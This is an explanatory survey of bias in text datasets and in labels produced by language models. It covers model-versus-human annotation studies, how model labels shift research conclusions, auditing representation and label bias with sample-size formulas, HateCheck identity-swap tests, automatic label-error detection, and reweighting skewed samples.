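Stolwijk and colleagues measured bias as the difference between the correlation in the model labels and the one in the hand labels. Across all the concepts they tested, F1 was not significantly related to this bias. For rationality, pairs with a higher F1 had more bias, so choosing the best-scoring model would have made the result worse. Random errors may explain part of this pattern, because they pull correlations towards zero. The correlation in the hand labels did not differ significantly from zero, so a very inaccurate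 model could look unbiased.

The researchers then used simulations to test whether the models made the same errors. If 20 annotators were each right 85% of the time and erred independently, all 20 would be right on about 4% of replies (0.85²⁰), and at least 13 would be right on nearly all of them. In fact, all 20 pairs matched the hand label on about 20% of replies, and at least 13 matched it on only about 80%.

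Because some replies may be easy to label, a second simulation allowed no errors on the 20% that every pair had labelled correctly. On the remaining replies, its annotators still matched the hand labels far more consistently than the models did. In the best-fitting simulation, annotators usually gave the models' most common label and deviated from it at random, except on the easy replies. The models therefore shared many errors, which a majority vote would preserve. But each model appeared in five pairs, with prompts that were mostly paraphrases of one another, so the simulations do not separate errors that different models share from errors that one model repeats across prompts.

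### How often model labels change a study's conclusion

Baumann and colleagues measured how using model labels instead of human labels affects research findings, across 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets. They used 18 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o families, with five to seven prompts per task, and collected 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test with the human labels and with each set of model labels, and counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

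| Labels from | Found a difference where there was none | Missed a real difference | Reversed a real difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random choice | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The overall risk is the average of two error rates, one for hypotheses with no real difference and one for hypotheses with a real difference. It is about 31% for the best models and about 50% for the smallest, which is hardly better than labelling at random. Even when a model led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was usually wrong. With GPT-4o, only 2.7% of the estimates for correctly detected differences were within 10% of the true size.

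The risk varied widely between tasks, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on tasks such as political ideology and factual accuracy. The risk was lower on average when F1 was high, but it could still be large. In one task, Baumann and colleagues found a risk of 50% for labels with an F1 of 0.93. The risk was not significantly related to agreement between human annotators. It was highest for results close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, where error rates approached 70%.

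Differences in prompt style, such as whether the prompt included examples, explained very little of the variation in risk. Yet a researcher who wanted a particular answer could almost always get it by trying different models and prompts. At least one combination produced a statistically significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, and at least one reversed the difference for 68.3% of the hypotheses where one did. Even with only the seven best models, false differences were still possible for 69.7% of the hypotheses with no real difference.

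These results treat the human labels as correct. The researchers removed texts on which annotators disagreed, but they could not find every disputed case because some datasets had only one label per text. They also compared significance tests, and changing a few labels can move a result from just below the arbitrary threshold to just above it. Some of the "wrong" conclusions therefore reflect only small differences.

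### What 21 remedies achieved

Baumann and colleagues also tested what researchers can do with a limited number of human labels, from 25 to 1,000. They varied three choices:

- which texts people label: a random sample, the texts on which the model reports least confidence, or those on which another model predicts errors
- how the analyst uses the labels: human labels alone, human labels with model labels for the remaining texts, or the same mixture with a statistical correction for the model's errors
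- which model to use: a random one, GPT-4o, or the one that best matches the human labels

The last choice does not apply when the analyst uses only human labels, so there are 21 combinations rather than 27.

Mixing human and model labels without a correction helped little. Analyses using the mixed labels found a difference in 30–38% of the cases where none existed, compared with the 5% that the significance threshold is meant to allow. Using 100 human labels and no model labels reduced this rate to about 10%.

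The statistical corrections, which use the human labels to estimate and remove the model's bias, also reduced false differences. One of them brought the rate of false differences down to the intended 5% with 100 human labels. But the corrections also missed more real differences, with the share missed rising by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture. An analyst who wants to avoid reporting a false discovery may accept that, but one checking whether a known effect recurs may not.

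Using 1,000 human labels alone gave the lowest overall risk on average, at about 20%. The study treated human labels as correct, so the remaining risk comes from the smaller sample. With very few human labels, adding labels from a strong model could still help. The method of choosing texts for human labelling made little difference. Choosing the best-matching model for each hypothesis lowered the risk by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

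*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) is more favourable to combining human and model labels. It cites work by Ludwig and co-authors (2025) in which adding model labels to human ones gave more precise estimates than human labels alone, with larger gains when the model labels were more reliable. The two findings are compatible because the value of model labels depends on how good they are for the task. The paper suggests having experts label 5–10% of the corpus. For 2,000 texts, that is only 100–200 labels, so the cautionary results from Baumann and colleagues are relevant.

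### Softened opinions and errors that cancel out

Some errors appear to come from a model's tendency to underuse certain labels. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three small models (Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) on public sets of labelled tweets. One set had 280 tweets about abortion, of which the reference labels classed 67.5% as against, 16.4% as in favour and 16.1% as neither. Zephyr classed only 27.9% as against, and Mistral and Qwen each classed 43.9% that way. All three models moved tweets from "against" to "neither". A researcher using Zephyr's labels would have reported that a minority of the tweets opposed abortion, when about two-thirds did.

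Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. Asking Mistral to reason before answering raised its estimate to 53.9%, but the same instruction lowered Qwen's to 40.7%. Adding a reminder about safety and fairness lowered Mistral's estimate to 37.1%.

In a sample of 500 tweets, 43.0% were hateful according to the reference labels, but Mistral labelled 75.2% as hateful and Qwen 70.6%. Zephyr matched the reference rate of 43.0% only because it missed about 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 of the other 285. These errors would not cancel in a corpus with less hate speech. If 10% of tweets were hateful and Zephyr made errors at the same rates, it would label 28% as hateful (0.1 × 0.684 + 0.9 × 0.239).

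Kotte suspects that the way developers train models to give acceptable answers contributes to these patterns, but the three models differ in too many other ways to establish this. All three date from 2023 or 2024 and are far weaker than current models, so the size of their errors is weak evidence of how a recent model would perform. Errors can cancel out in the overall rate with any annotator, so an analyst should also check recall and false positive rates.

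### Agreement with human coders

Language models do better than human annotators in many comparisons. In an influential 2023 study, Gilardi and co-authors found that ChatGPT agreed with reference labels more often than crowd workers did. Crowd workers are people who do small paid tasks online, often with little training. Other researchers have since found that models are better than human annotators at some tasks, such as identifying topics.

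In a newer and broader comparison, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) also question whether human labels should count as the truth. They repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science papers, with 100 randomly chosen texts from each. The three researchers, all PhD students, labelled the texts independently, as did 13 models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

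On the seven tasks where the human coders agreed most, their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61. Agreement between humans and models ranged from 0.47 to 0.64, excluding the oldest model, Mistral 7B. On the other seven tasks, alpha was 0.28 among the humans and 0.29–0.44 between humans and models. The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers, who labelled 20 texts per task and agreed with the three coders consistently less than the models did.

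The models also had trouble with the texts that people found difficult. When two of the three coders agreed on a text in the first seven tasks, the 13 models matched the third coder 89% of the time on average. When the two disagreed, the average fell to 66%. Rewriting one vague codebook raised agreement among the human coders from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models came close to that level with the new instructions. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that many apparent model errors result from unclear texts or rules.

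This is good evidence that a capable model can replace an untrained coder on many tasks. It is weaker evidence that a model can replace a trained team, because the three coders had no practice round and did not discuss difficult cases. The study also did not compare errors between groups of writers, so it does not settle the question of bias.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest sending the texts on which models disagree to human reviewers. This should help find unclear rules, but it will miss the shared errors that Stolwijk and colleagues found, because the models agree on those. Reviewers should therefore also see a random sample of texts on which the models agree.

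### Estimating what a group thinks

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fallback to Frontline* that a model can be better than a person at estimating a group's average view, such as what the group finds offensive, even though the model has no experience of being a target of abuse. One member of the group can report only one opinion, and people who guess what others think tend to rely on their own social circle.

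One test used 120 online comments. At least 50 members of each target group had said whether they personally found a comment toxic, and the share who said yes served as the true value. Other people and several GPT models then estimated what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find it toxic. A single estimate from a GPT model was closer to the true value than a single person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group. For women's views, it was about as accurate as averaging the personal opinions of three to five women.

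An average of three to five opinions is not very precise, however. If half of a group finds a comment toxic and *k* randomly chosen members give their opinions, the standard error of their average is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / *k*)

For four people, this is 25 percentage points. A model's estimate is therefore useful to a project that would otherwise ask three people about each text, but much less useful to one that can ask 50. Asking more people keeps reducing the error, while asking the same model again barely helps because it gives nearly the same answer each time.

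A model can also err in the same direction across many comments. Some of the models overestimated how many people would find the comments toxic, while people who guessed others' views underestimated it. Averaging over a corpus would not remove either error. Amin and colleagues expect models to do worse for small groups and for combinations of traits because they have less training text on them. Letting models reason before answering could also make the estimates worse. The researchers attribute this to reasoning models applying a definition of toxicity instead of estimating what people would say.

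### Newer models and missing evidence

Models released in 2026 make fewer of some errors. In the test with peer reviews from 2020, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled none as AI-written in any of the 11 set-ups, and GPT-5.5 never labelled more than about 1% as AI-written. In a second task, models had to pick which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the later day was correct about half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the later day in 48% to 63% of its answers, depending on the set-up. Each set-up had at most 100 pairs of days, so chance could explain part of that range.

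Thomas and colleagues used these tasks to test a safeguard against researchers choosing a set-up because it gives the result they want. The researcher publishes the full procedure in advance and runs it on the first suitable model released afterwards. Across 20 models, from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.8, false findings did not recur with the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. The average wait for a new model was about two weeks. The safeguard makes deliberate manipulation harder but does not correct errors that successive models share.

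Better general knowledge can create a different problem, because a model may label a person from what it knows about the name rather than from the text. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested this on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, using short texts about ordinary people who were given the names of 995 public figures. All three models followed the text when it contradicted what was known about the famous person, for example by calling an actor a plumber. When the text did not mention occupation, age or country, the right answer was "cannot determine", but GPT-5.6 Luna gave the famous person's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than it did for invented names. The differences were 14.9 points for age and 6.8 for country.

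Checking these labels against an encyclopedia would not reveal the problem, because 98.6% of them were true of the famous person. They can still bias a study of what texts say. If a researcher compares how often news stories mention men's and women's occupations, and more of the men are famous, the model may fill in more occupations for men where the stories mention none.

The effect grew by 12.4 points when the prompt included a promise of a bonus for giving a specific category, and by 8.7 points when it included a threat to remove inaccurate annotators. Replacing names with a placeholder eliminated the effect, as did telling the model that the person was not a famous namesake. Both remedies had drawbacks when the task was to label gender, since a name can be legitimate evidence of gender.

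### People who check suggested labels

Many projects have a model suggest a label and a person accept or correct it. This, known as pre-labelling or pre-annotation, is faster than labelling from scratch, but people can rely too much on the suggestions.

A recruitment experiment shows how strongly AI suggestions can influence people's decisions. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations using simulated AI models whose suggestions favoured applicants of certain races. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants' choices showed little bias without suggestions, but that they followed severely biased suggestions about 90% of the time.

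Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied which errors people catch. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had actually chosen the figures themselves and planted errors in some of them. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for which figures count.

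Participants who had to enter the right figure after rejecting a suggestion caught fewer errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy hardly changed (68% with the requirement, 66% without). Neither a bonus for the most accurate participants nor the quality of the first three suggestions made a clear difference.

Attitudes to AI mattered more than age, sex or ethnicity. People sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues measured these attitudes in a survey a week earlier, but fewer than half of the participants took it. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it does not show whether pre-labelling made people more or less accurate.

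If annotators check a model's abuse labels in the same way, they will correct obvious mistakes but miss many errors of interpretation, which are the most likely to differ between groups. Suppose a model labels 5% of group A's harmless posts and 15% of group B's as abusive because it misreads B's slang. If reviewers catch 31% of these errors in both groups, the false positive rates fall to 3.5% and 10.4%, leaving a gap of 6.9 points.

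Reviewers who all see the same suggestions can agree closely even if the gap remains. To measure the suggestions' influence, analysts can hide them for a random sample of each group's texts and compare the resulting labels with those of reviewers who saw the suggestions.

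## Testing a dataset for representation and label bias

An analyst tests a finished dataset for representation bias by comparing the corpus with the target population, and for label bias by comparing the recorded labels with reference labels. The representation test comes first, because a group with very few texts provides too little material to test its labels. Both tests should use the original texts, since pre-processing can delete the words that reveal a group. Tools such as preText cannot replace either test, because they only compare versions of a corpus with one another.

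### Comparing the corpus with the target population

The analyst first needs figures on the target population from outside the dataset, such as a census for a city's residents or a survey for a platform's users. The analyst then calculates each group's share of the authors, the texts and the people mentioned separately, because these shares can differ widely.

Suppose women are 50% of a city's adults. In a corpus of posts about local politics, they hold 40% of the accounts, write 25% of the posts and make up 45% of the people mentioned. The drop from 50% to 40% comes from who uses the platform and whose posts the search found. The drop from 40% to 25% occurs because women in the corpus post half as often as men. Averaging within accounts removes the second drop but not the first. An analyst who counted only mentions would find 45% and might conclude that the corpus represents women well.

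Counting texts in a dialect raises a similar problem, because the texts may not resemble what most speakers write. Deas and colleagues searched C4 for word sequences that also occur in published hip hop lyrics and found lyrics among the documents classed as African American English (AAE). Many lyrics are authentic AAE, but they differ from everyday speech.

Benchmarks for dialects are also hard to find. Deas and colleagues compare AAE's share of each corpus with US demographics, but demographics do not measure how much people use a dialect. Many Black Americans do not use AAE, some other people do, and speakers do not use it in everything they write. AAE's share was below 0.2% in every corpus, while Black Americans are more than a tenth of the US population. AAE is therefore very probably under-represented, but the comparison cannot show by how much.

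### The Demographic Representation Score

To measure how evenly a corpus mentions different groups, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, use the Demographic Representation Score. Software counts the words that clearly refer to each group, such as "he" and "she", and calculates each group's share of the total. With *M* groups:

score = ½ × sum over all groups of |group's share − 1/*M*|

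A score of 0 means that all groups have equal shares. The score is highest when only one group appears, at 1 − 1/*M*, which is 0.5 for two groups and 0.8 for five. The paper gives the maximum as 1/*M*, but this is right only for two groups. For five religions, that formula would give a maximum of 0.2, but the paper reports a score of 0.41 for religion.

The test corpus contained 50 million tokens of news, Wikipedia articles and other web pages. It had 592,243 male words and 235,461 female words, or 71.6% and 28.4%. Each share is 21.6 percentage points from 50%, so the score is 0.216. For religion, 61% of the counted words referred to Christianity and 1.4% to Buddhism.

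The score depends on the word lists. A language model suggested words, and a person removed names, ambiguous words such as "monk", and words merely associated with a group, such as "European" for Christianity. The final lists had 83 words for young people and 81 for old people but only 19 for middle-aged people. Writers seldom mention that someone is middle-aged, so a low count does not mean that the texts leave such people out.

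Shortening all three age lists to 19 words changed the score by only 0.008, so rare words have little effect on it. The counts may still not reflect how many people appear, because an article that calls a senator "she" ten times adds ten to the count, while one that uses only her surname adds nothing.

The score also measures distance from equal shares, which may not be the right target. If the corpus covered an occupation in which 70% of workers are men, 71.6% male words would be almost proportionate. Replacing 1/*M* with each group's share of the target population, as Görge and colleagues suggest for such cases, would lower the score from 0.216 to 0.016.

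A better dataset score does not guarantee a less biased model. Görge and colleagues removed strongly stereotyped sentences and replaced male words with female ones, which lowered the gender score to 0.080. They then trained three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the edited text, but the models did not consistently do better on bias benchmarks. On a benchmark built from Reddit comments, where 0 is ideal, the largest model moved from −4.75 to −1.55. When the researchers instead trained it on similar text without these changes, it reached −1.16. Further training therefore explains the improvement at least as well as rebalancing does. The models had already learned from far more text than the test corpus contained, so the experiment does not show what would happen if developers balanced all the training text from the start.

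### Relabelling a sample from each group

To test the labels, the analyst draws a random sample of texts from each group, shuffles the groups together and hides the recorded labels, because people who check suggested labels tend to miss errors of interpretation. Annotators who know the category definitions and understand the writers' dialects then label the texts again. At least two people should label each text independently before discussing their disagreements. The same people should label every group's texts, so that a difference between groups cannot come from using different annotators.

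The new labels serve as reference labels for calculating each group's false positive rate and recall. The number of texts needed to compare two groups depends on how far apart their rates are:

texts per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' rates. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's power) at the usual 5% significance level. For false positive rates of 5% and 15%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.175 / 0.01, or about 140 truly harmless texts per group. Comparing recall requires a much larger random sample when abuse is rare, because recall is calculated only from the abusive texts.

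| Difference to detect | Texts of the relevant kind per group | Texts to relabel per group if 10% are abusive | Texts to relabel per group if 1% are abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate of 5% or 15% | 140 harmless | 160 | 140 |
| False positive rate of 5% or 7% | 2,200 harmless | 2,400 | 2,200 |
| Recall of 80% or 60% | 80 abusive | 800 | 8,000 |
| Recall of 80% or 70% | 290 abusive | 2,900 | 29,000 |

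A small audit may find no significant difference between groups even when the labels are biased. With 140 harmless texts per group and observed mislabeling rates of 5% and 7%, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −4 to +8 percentage points. Comparing many groups raises the risk of false alarms, so ten independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one.

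Analysts can reduce the work by sampling separately from texts labelled abusive and texts labelled harmless. Suppose group B has 10,000 texts, of which 2,150 are labelled abusive. Annotators relabel 200 of these and judge 74 to be abusive, then relabel 200 of the other 7,850 and judge 5 to be abusive. Scaled up to the whole group, these counts give about 796 correctly labelled abusive texts and 196 missed ones, so recall is 796 / 992, or 80%. The false positive rate is 1,354 / 9,008, or 15%. The recall estimate is still rough because the annotators found only five missed texts, and chance variation in that number alone could put recall anywhere from about 64% to 93%.

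Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, tested emotion-detection software against labels from informed annotators. They selected 875 tweets posted in Los Angeles between 2010 and 2014, about half of them with many features of African American English (AAE). Three African American annotators who speak AAE supplied all the reference labels for that half, and the full team labelled the rest. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the tweets with few AAE features and 60% of those with many. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, made this error much less often, but its error rate was 2.8 times as high for the AAE tweets as for the others.

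A gap as wide as SpanEmo's is easy to detect even in a small sample, but other parts of the design could have affected its size. The researchers counted an emotion as present if SpanEmo gave it a score of only 0.05, which makes false positives more likely. Their measure of AAE also included two features based on profanity, so some of the gap may come from swearing. The two halves also had different annotator panels. The AAE speakers generally reported more anger than the other annotators, which should have reduced false positives for anger in the AAE tweets. The other annotators reported more disgust in the AAE tweets, so the choice of panel may have widened the gap for disgust.

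### Gaps in a classifier's predictions

Relabelling is slow, so researchers often train a classifier on a dataset and compare how often it flags texts from different groups. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) applies this method to five sets of labelled tweets. Three are the collections by Waseem and Hovy, Davidson and co-authors, and Founta and co-authors. The other two are a 2016 dataset that Zeerak Waseem had activists label and a 2017 harassment dataset by Jennifer Golbeck and co-authors.

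The researchers trained the same type of simple classifier on each dataset, using counts of words and short phrases. They then applied the classifiers to samples of tweets from people whose language the 2016 dialect classifier had identified as mostly AAE or mostly white-aligned. The samples came from 1.1 million AAE tweets and 14.5 million white-aligned ones.

| Training data | Predicted label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
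|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Davidson and co-authors | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Davidson and co-authors | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Golbeck and co-authors | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Founta and co-authors | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Founta and co-authors | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

The gaps are large and nearly all in the same direction, but they do not prove that any training label was wrong. The AAE and white-aligned tweets had no reference labels, so a higher rate could reflect more tweets that were offensive, more false positives, or both.

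Davidson and colleagues tried to allow for differences in vocabulary by comparing only tweets that contained the same word. They chose a reclaimed racial slur, which appeared in 2.25% of the AAE tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones, and a common sexist insult, which appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%. The classifier trained on Davidson and co-authors' 2017 data labelled nearly all tweets with either word as hateful or offensive, whichever group they came from. The two words can therefore account for about 3 points of the 14-point gap between the groups' combined rates (22.2% and 8.4%), and other differences in language must explain the rest.

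This comparison does not show whether the labels were right. Davidson and colleagues note that AAE speakers typically use the reclaimed slur innocuously. If annotators labelled those uses offensive, the classifier learned their error, which is harmful even if the classifier treats both groups alike.

A gap can also arise when every training label is correct. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that 97% of the tweets classed as AAE in the test portion of the 2017 dataset had a toxic label. The original keyword search probably returned few ordinary AAE tweets. A classifier trained on such data can learn that AAE spelling predicts abuse because the data contain hardly any harmless examples. The cause would then be the selection of tweets, and relabelling them would not help.

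The same shortage makes it hard to measure false positives. Xia and colleagues had only 49 AAE tweets labeled non-toxic in that test set, so their false positive rate of 38% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. When they changed the training method to reduce bias, the rate rose to 43%, but with so few tweets the increase could easily be due to chance.

A gap in predictions is still useful as a quick first check. The analyst can have informed annotators relabel a random sample of the flagged texts from each group to see how many are really abusive. If the classifier makes more errors on one group, the analyst can check the training labels for that group.

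### Swapping identity terms

Another test changes the group named in a text and leaves everything else the same. If an annotator or classifier labels "I hate immigrants" as hateful but "I hate women" as harmless, the difference must come from the identity term. This test does not require knowing how common abuse is in each group.

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) presents 3,728 short English test cases for hate speech classifiers, based on earlier research and interviews with staff of organisations that deal with online hate. The cases form 29 tests, each covering one kind of hateful or harmless text, such as threats, misspelled hate and quotations that condemn hate. Most cases come from templates such as "I hate [IDENTITY]", which the researchers filled in for seven groups.

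Analysts can use HateCheck, a test for classifiers, to compare datasets by training the same type of model on each. Röttger and colleagues trained the 2018 model BERT on two collections of tweets. The version trained on the 2017 data by Davidson and co-authors correctly classified 35% of the cases about women and 69–74% of the cases about each other group. The version trained on the data by Founta and co-authors correctly classified 52% of the cases about women but only 37% of the cases about disabled people. Because both versions had the same model design, the difference must come mainly from the training data. The test does not show whether wrong labels or missing examples caused it.

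Newer models do far better on HateCheck overall but still treat some groups differently. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four language models in September 2026 on the 421 templates that exist in identical form for all seven groups. On the whole of HateCheck, each model's balanced accuracy was above 95%. For each group, they calculated:

excess error = average over templates of (error for this group − average error for the other six groups)

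Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but labelled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not significantly reduce the gap for women. Hy4's gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points because the definition mentioned national origin but not immigration, and the model applied the definition literally.

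Using identical templates for each group also avoided overstating bias against Black people. On the full set, another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless cases about Black people but no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. Most of its errors there involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On the shared templates, the excess for Black people was only 3.6 points.

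A swap test assumes that the right label stays the same when the identity term changes, but it is not always clear that it does. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to an individual, while "that trans person" draws attention to the trait. A threat to murder "that woman" may therefore have nothing to do with her sex, even though HateCheck classes it as hateful. Some of the gap that Wang and Song found may come from this difference in meaning.

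Swapping terms in real texts is harder still. In the corpus that Görge and colleagues used, software changed words for gender, age or religion. A reviewer judged 40% to 77% of its decisions correct for gender but only 6% to 46% for religion, depending on the method. Some swaps produced ungrammatical sentences or false statements about history. Analysts should have people check the swapped texts before using them as a test.

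*HateDay*'s tests on random tweets showed that good results on HateCheck do not guarantee good results on real posts. HateCheck's cases average nine words and have deliberately clear labels. Röttger and colleagues left out humour because people disagree about which jokes are hateful. The identity swaps test how a classifier treats text about a group, so it could pass them and still mislabel text that the group writes in its own dialect.

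Tests in other languages have to cover different problems. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but omits reclaimed slurs because most lack direct equivalents. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) uses native speakers and local experts to create cases for Southeast Asian languages. The models in that study had trouble with regional slang, which a direct translation of the English cases would not have tested.

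### Automatic detection of label errors

Some software searches a dataset for wrong labels without any reference labels. A common method, confident learning, works in three steps:

1. Divide the dataset into parts and train a classifier on all but one. Use it to predict the labels in the remaining part, and repeat until every text has a prediction from a classifier that was not trained on it.
2. For each label, calculate the average probability that the classifiers gave it among the texts that carry it. This average is the threshold for that label.
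3. Flag a text if the predicted probability of a different label is above that label's threshold.

If texts labelled abusive have an average predicted probability of abuse of 0.7, confident learning flags a text labelled harmless whose predicted probability of abuse is 0.85. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) compares confident learning with dataset cartography on three Russian text collections. Dataset cartography examines how a model's predictions for each text change during training. If the model repeatedly assigns a low probability to a text's recorded label, that label may be wrong.

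These methods can direct reviewers to suspicious texts, but they miss many errors. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) reports that confident learning tends to raise few false alarms but leave many wrong labels undetected.

The most serious weakness of using a classifier to audit label bias is that it can learn the annotators' consistent errors. Suppose a slang word appears in 200 harmless texts, and annotators labelled 180 of them abusive. The classifier learns to associate the word with abuse, so its predictions match the 180 wrong labels and it may flag the 20 correct ones as errors. An analyst who changed every flagged label would make the bias worse.

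An audit of RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies, shows that models can learn to reproduce most of a dataset's label errors. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed the whole collection and judged about 10.5% of the labels wrong, ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. If the test portion has the same error rate, a model that classified every document correctly would score about 89.5%. To reach the best reported score, 98.8%, a model would have to reproduce almost nine in ten of the wrong labels.

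This is partly because 35.2% of the test documents had a near-copy in the training data, possibly with the same wrong label. The original release had no category definitions, so Larson and Leach had to write their own, and some "errors" may reflect a different idea of what counts as a letter. Either way, comparing labels with a model's predictions would reveal few of these cases.

### Why agreement can hide bias

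Measures of agreement between annotators have the same weakness. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 texts, 100 of which are abusive. Cohen's kappa depends not only on how many errors they make but also on whether they make the same ones:

| Annotators' errors | Recall | False positive rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 5% | 0.46 |
| Independent | 80% | 15% | 0.23 |
| Identical | 80% | 15% | 1.00 |

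The third pair agrees perfectly but mislabels three times as many harmless texts as the first. A project that required a kappa of at least 0.7 would accept the third pair and reject the first.

The choice of texts also affects agreement. In HateCheck, five annotators labelled each case and reached a kappa of 0.93, largely because the researchers had written cases with clear answers. The score is evidence that these cases are unambiguous, but ordinary posts would be harder to label.

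Agreement between different kinds of annotators is more informative. Dorn and colleagues found that models generally agreed more with annotators who did not speak AAE than with those who did. Using only the non-speakers' labels as the reference would have made the models look more accurate. Low agreement between groups identifies texts for people with relevant knowledge to review, though it does not show which group is right.

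When several models disagree with the same reference labels, the cause can also be a problem with the definition. Wang and Song found 26 HateCheck cases where all four models disagreed with the reference label, when independent errors would have produced about three. Of these, 24 insulted individuals or unprotected groups. The models called them hate speech, but HateCheck reserves that label for abuse of protected groups. An auditor who finds such a pattern should decide which definition the study needs before counting the labels as errors.

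### The risks of inferring authors' groups

Most of these tests require knowing which group wrote each text, but few datasets record this. Analysts often infer it from dialect, names or location, and mistakes in this inference can hide a real gap. Suppose the recorded labels have a false positive rate of 5% for group A and 15% for group B. If only 42% of the texts assigned to B were actually written by B, as with the weak dialect classifier on C4, and the rest have A's rate, the measured rate for B is 9.2% (0.42 × 15 + 0.58 × 5). The gap then appears to be 4.2 points instead of 10, and detecting it takes about 580 harmless texts per group instead of 140.

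Assigning texts to the wrong group can also create a gap. If the software uses swear words as a sign that a text belongs to B, it will assign more offensive texts to B, whoever wrote them. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the words associated with abuse in their datasets may also have helped the dialect classifier identify AAE. They selected people who used mostly AAE across their tweets, so they may have missed those who switch between AAE and standard English. A gap among the people they selected may therefore not apply to Black Twitter users in general.

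Inferring personal traits can also harm the people who wrote the texts. A file that links accounts to a guessed ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation could expose people to harassment if it leaked, even where the guess was wrong. Location data carries a similar risk, because repeated coordinates can reveal where someone lives. Dorn and colleagues matched tweets to census areas, which avoids guessing each author's race but can show only that a result differs between neighbourhoods. Predictions of anger were more common in areas with more Black residents (correlation 0.27), but without reference labels for those tweets, this does not show how many predictions were wrong.

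Asking a random sample of authors to describe themselves is usually more accurate than inferring their groups, although those who answer may differ from those who don't. For a question about dialect, speakers of the dialect can label a text's language without guessing anything about its author. Analysts who must infer authors' groups can store the group codes separately from account names, publish only each group's totals and error rates, and delete the codes after the audit.

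## Correcting estimates made from skewed samples and biased labels

An audit measures how much the corpus differs from the population and how often the labels are wrong for each group. Analysts can use these figures to correct an estimate, such as the share of abusive posts, without changing any individual label.

### Weighting texts by group

In the policy example, group B makes up 20% of the population but only 10% of the corpus, which lowers estimated support from 46% to 43%. An analyst who knows the true shares can weight texts by the method used for annotators, dividing each group's share of the population by its share of the corpus. Each text from B gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.1 = 2, and each text from A gets 0.8 / 0.9 = 0.89. B's texts then carry 20% of the total weight, and the estimate returns to 46%.

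Weighting works only if the B texts in the corpus are typical of B. Suppose support is 70% in B as a whole but 60% among the members who wrote those texts. Weighting then raises the estimate from 42% to 44%, which is still below the true 46%. If support among those members were only 30%, weighting would lower the estimate from 39% to 38% and increase the error.

Weighting cannot correct for a group with no texts, because there are no texts to weight. The analyst can still put bounds on the estimate. If group A is 80% of the population and 40% of it supports a policy, and group B is the other 20% but has no texts, overall support is between 32% and 52%. A small survey of B would narrow that range, but collecting more texts from A would not.

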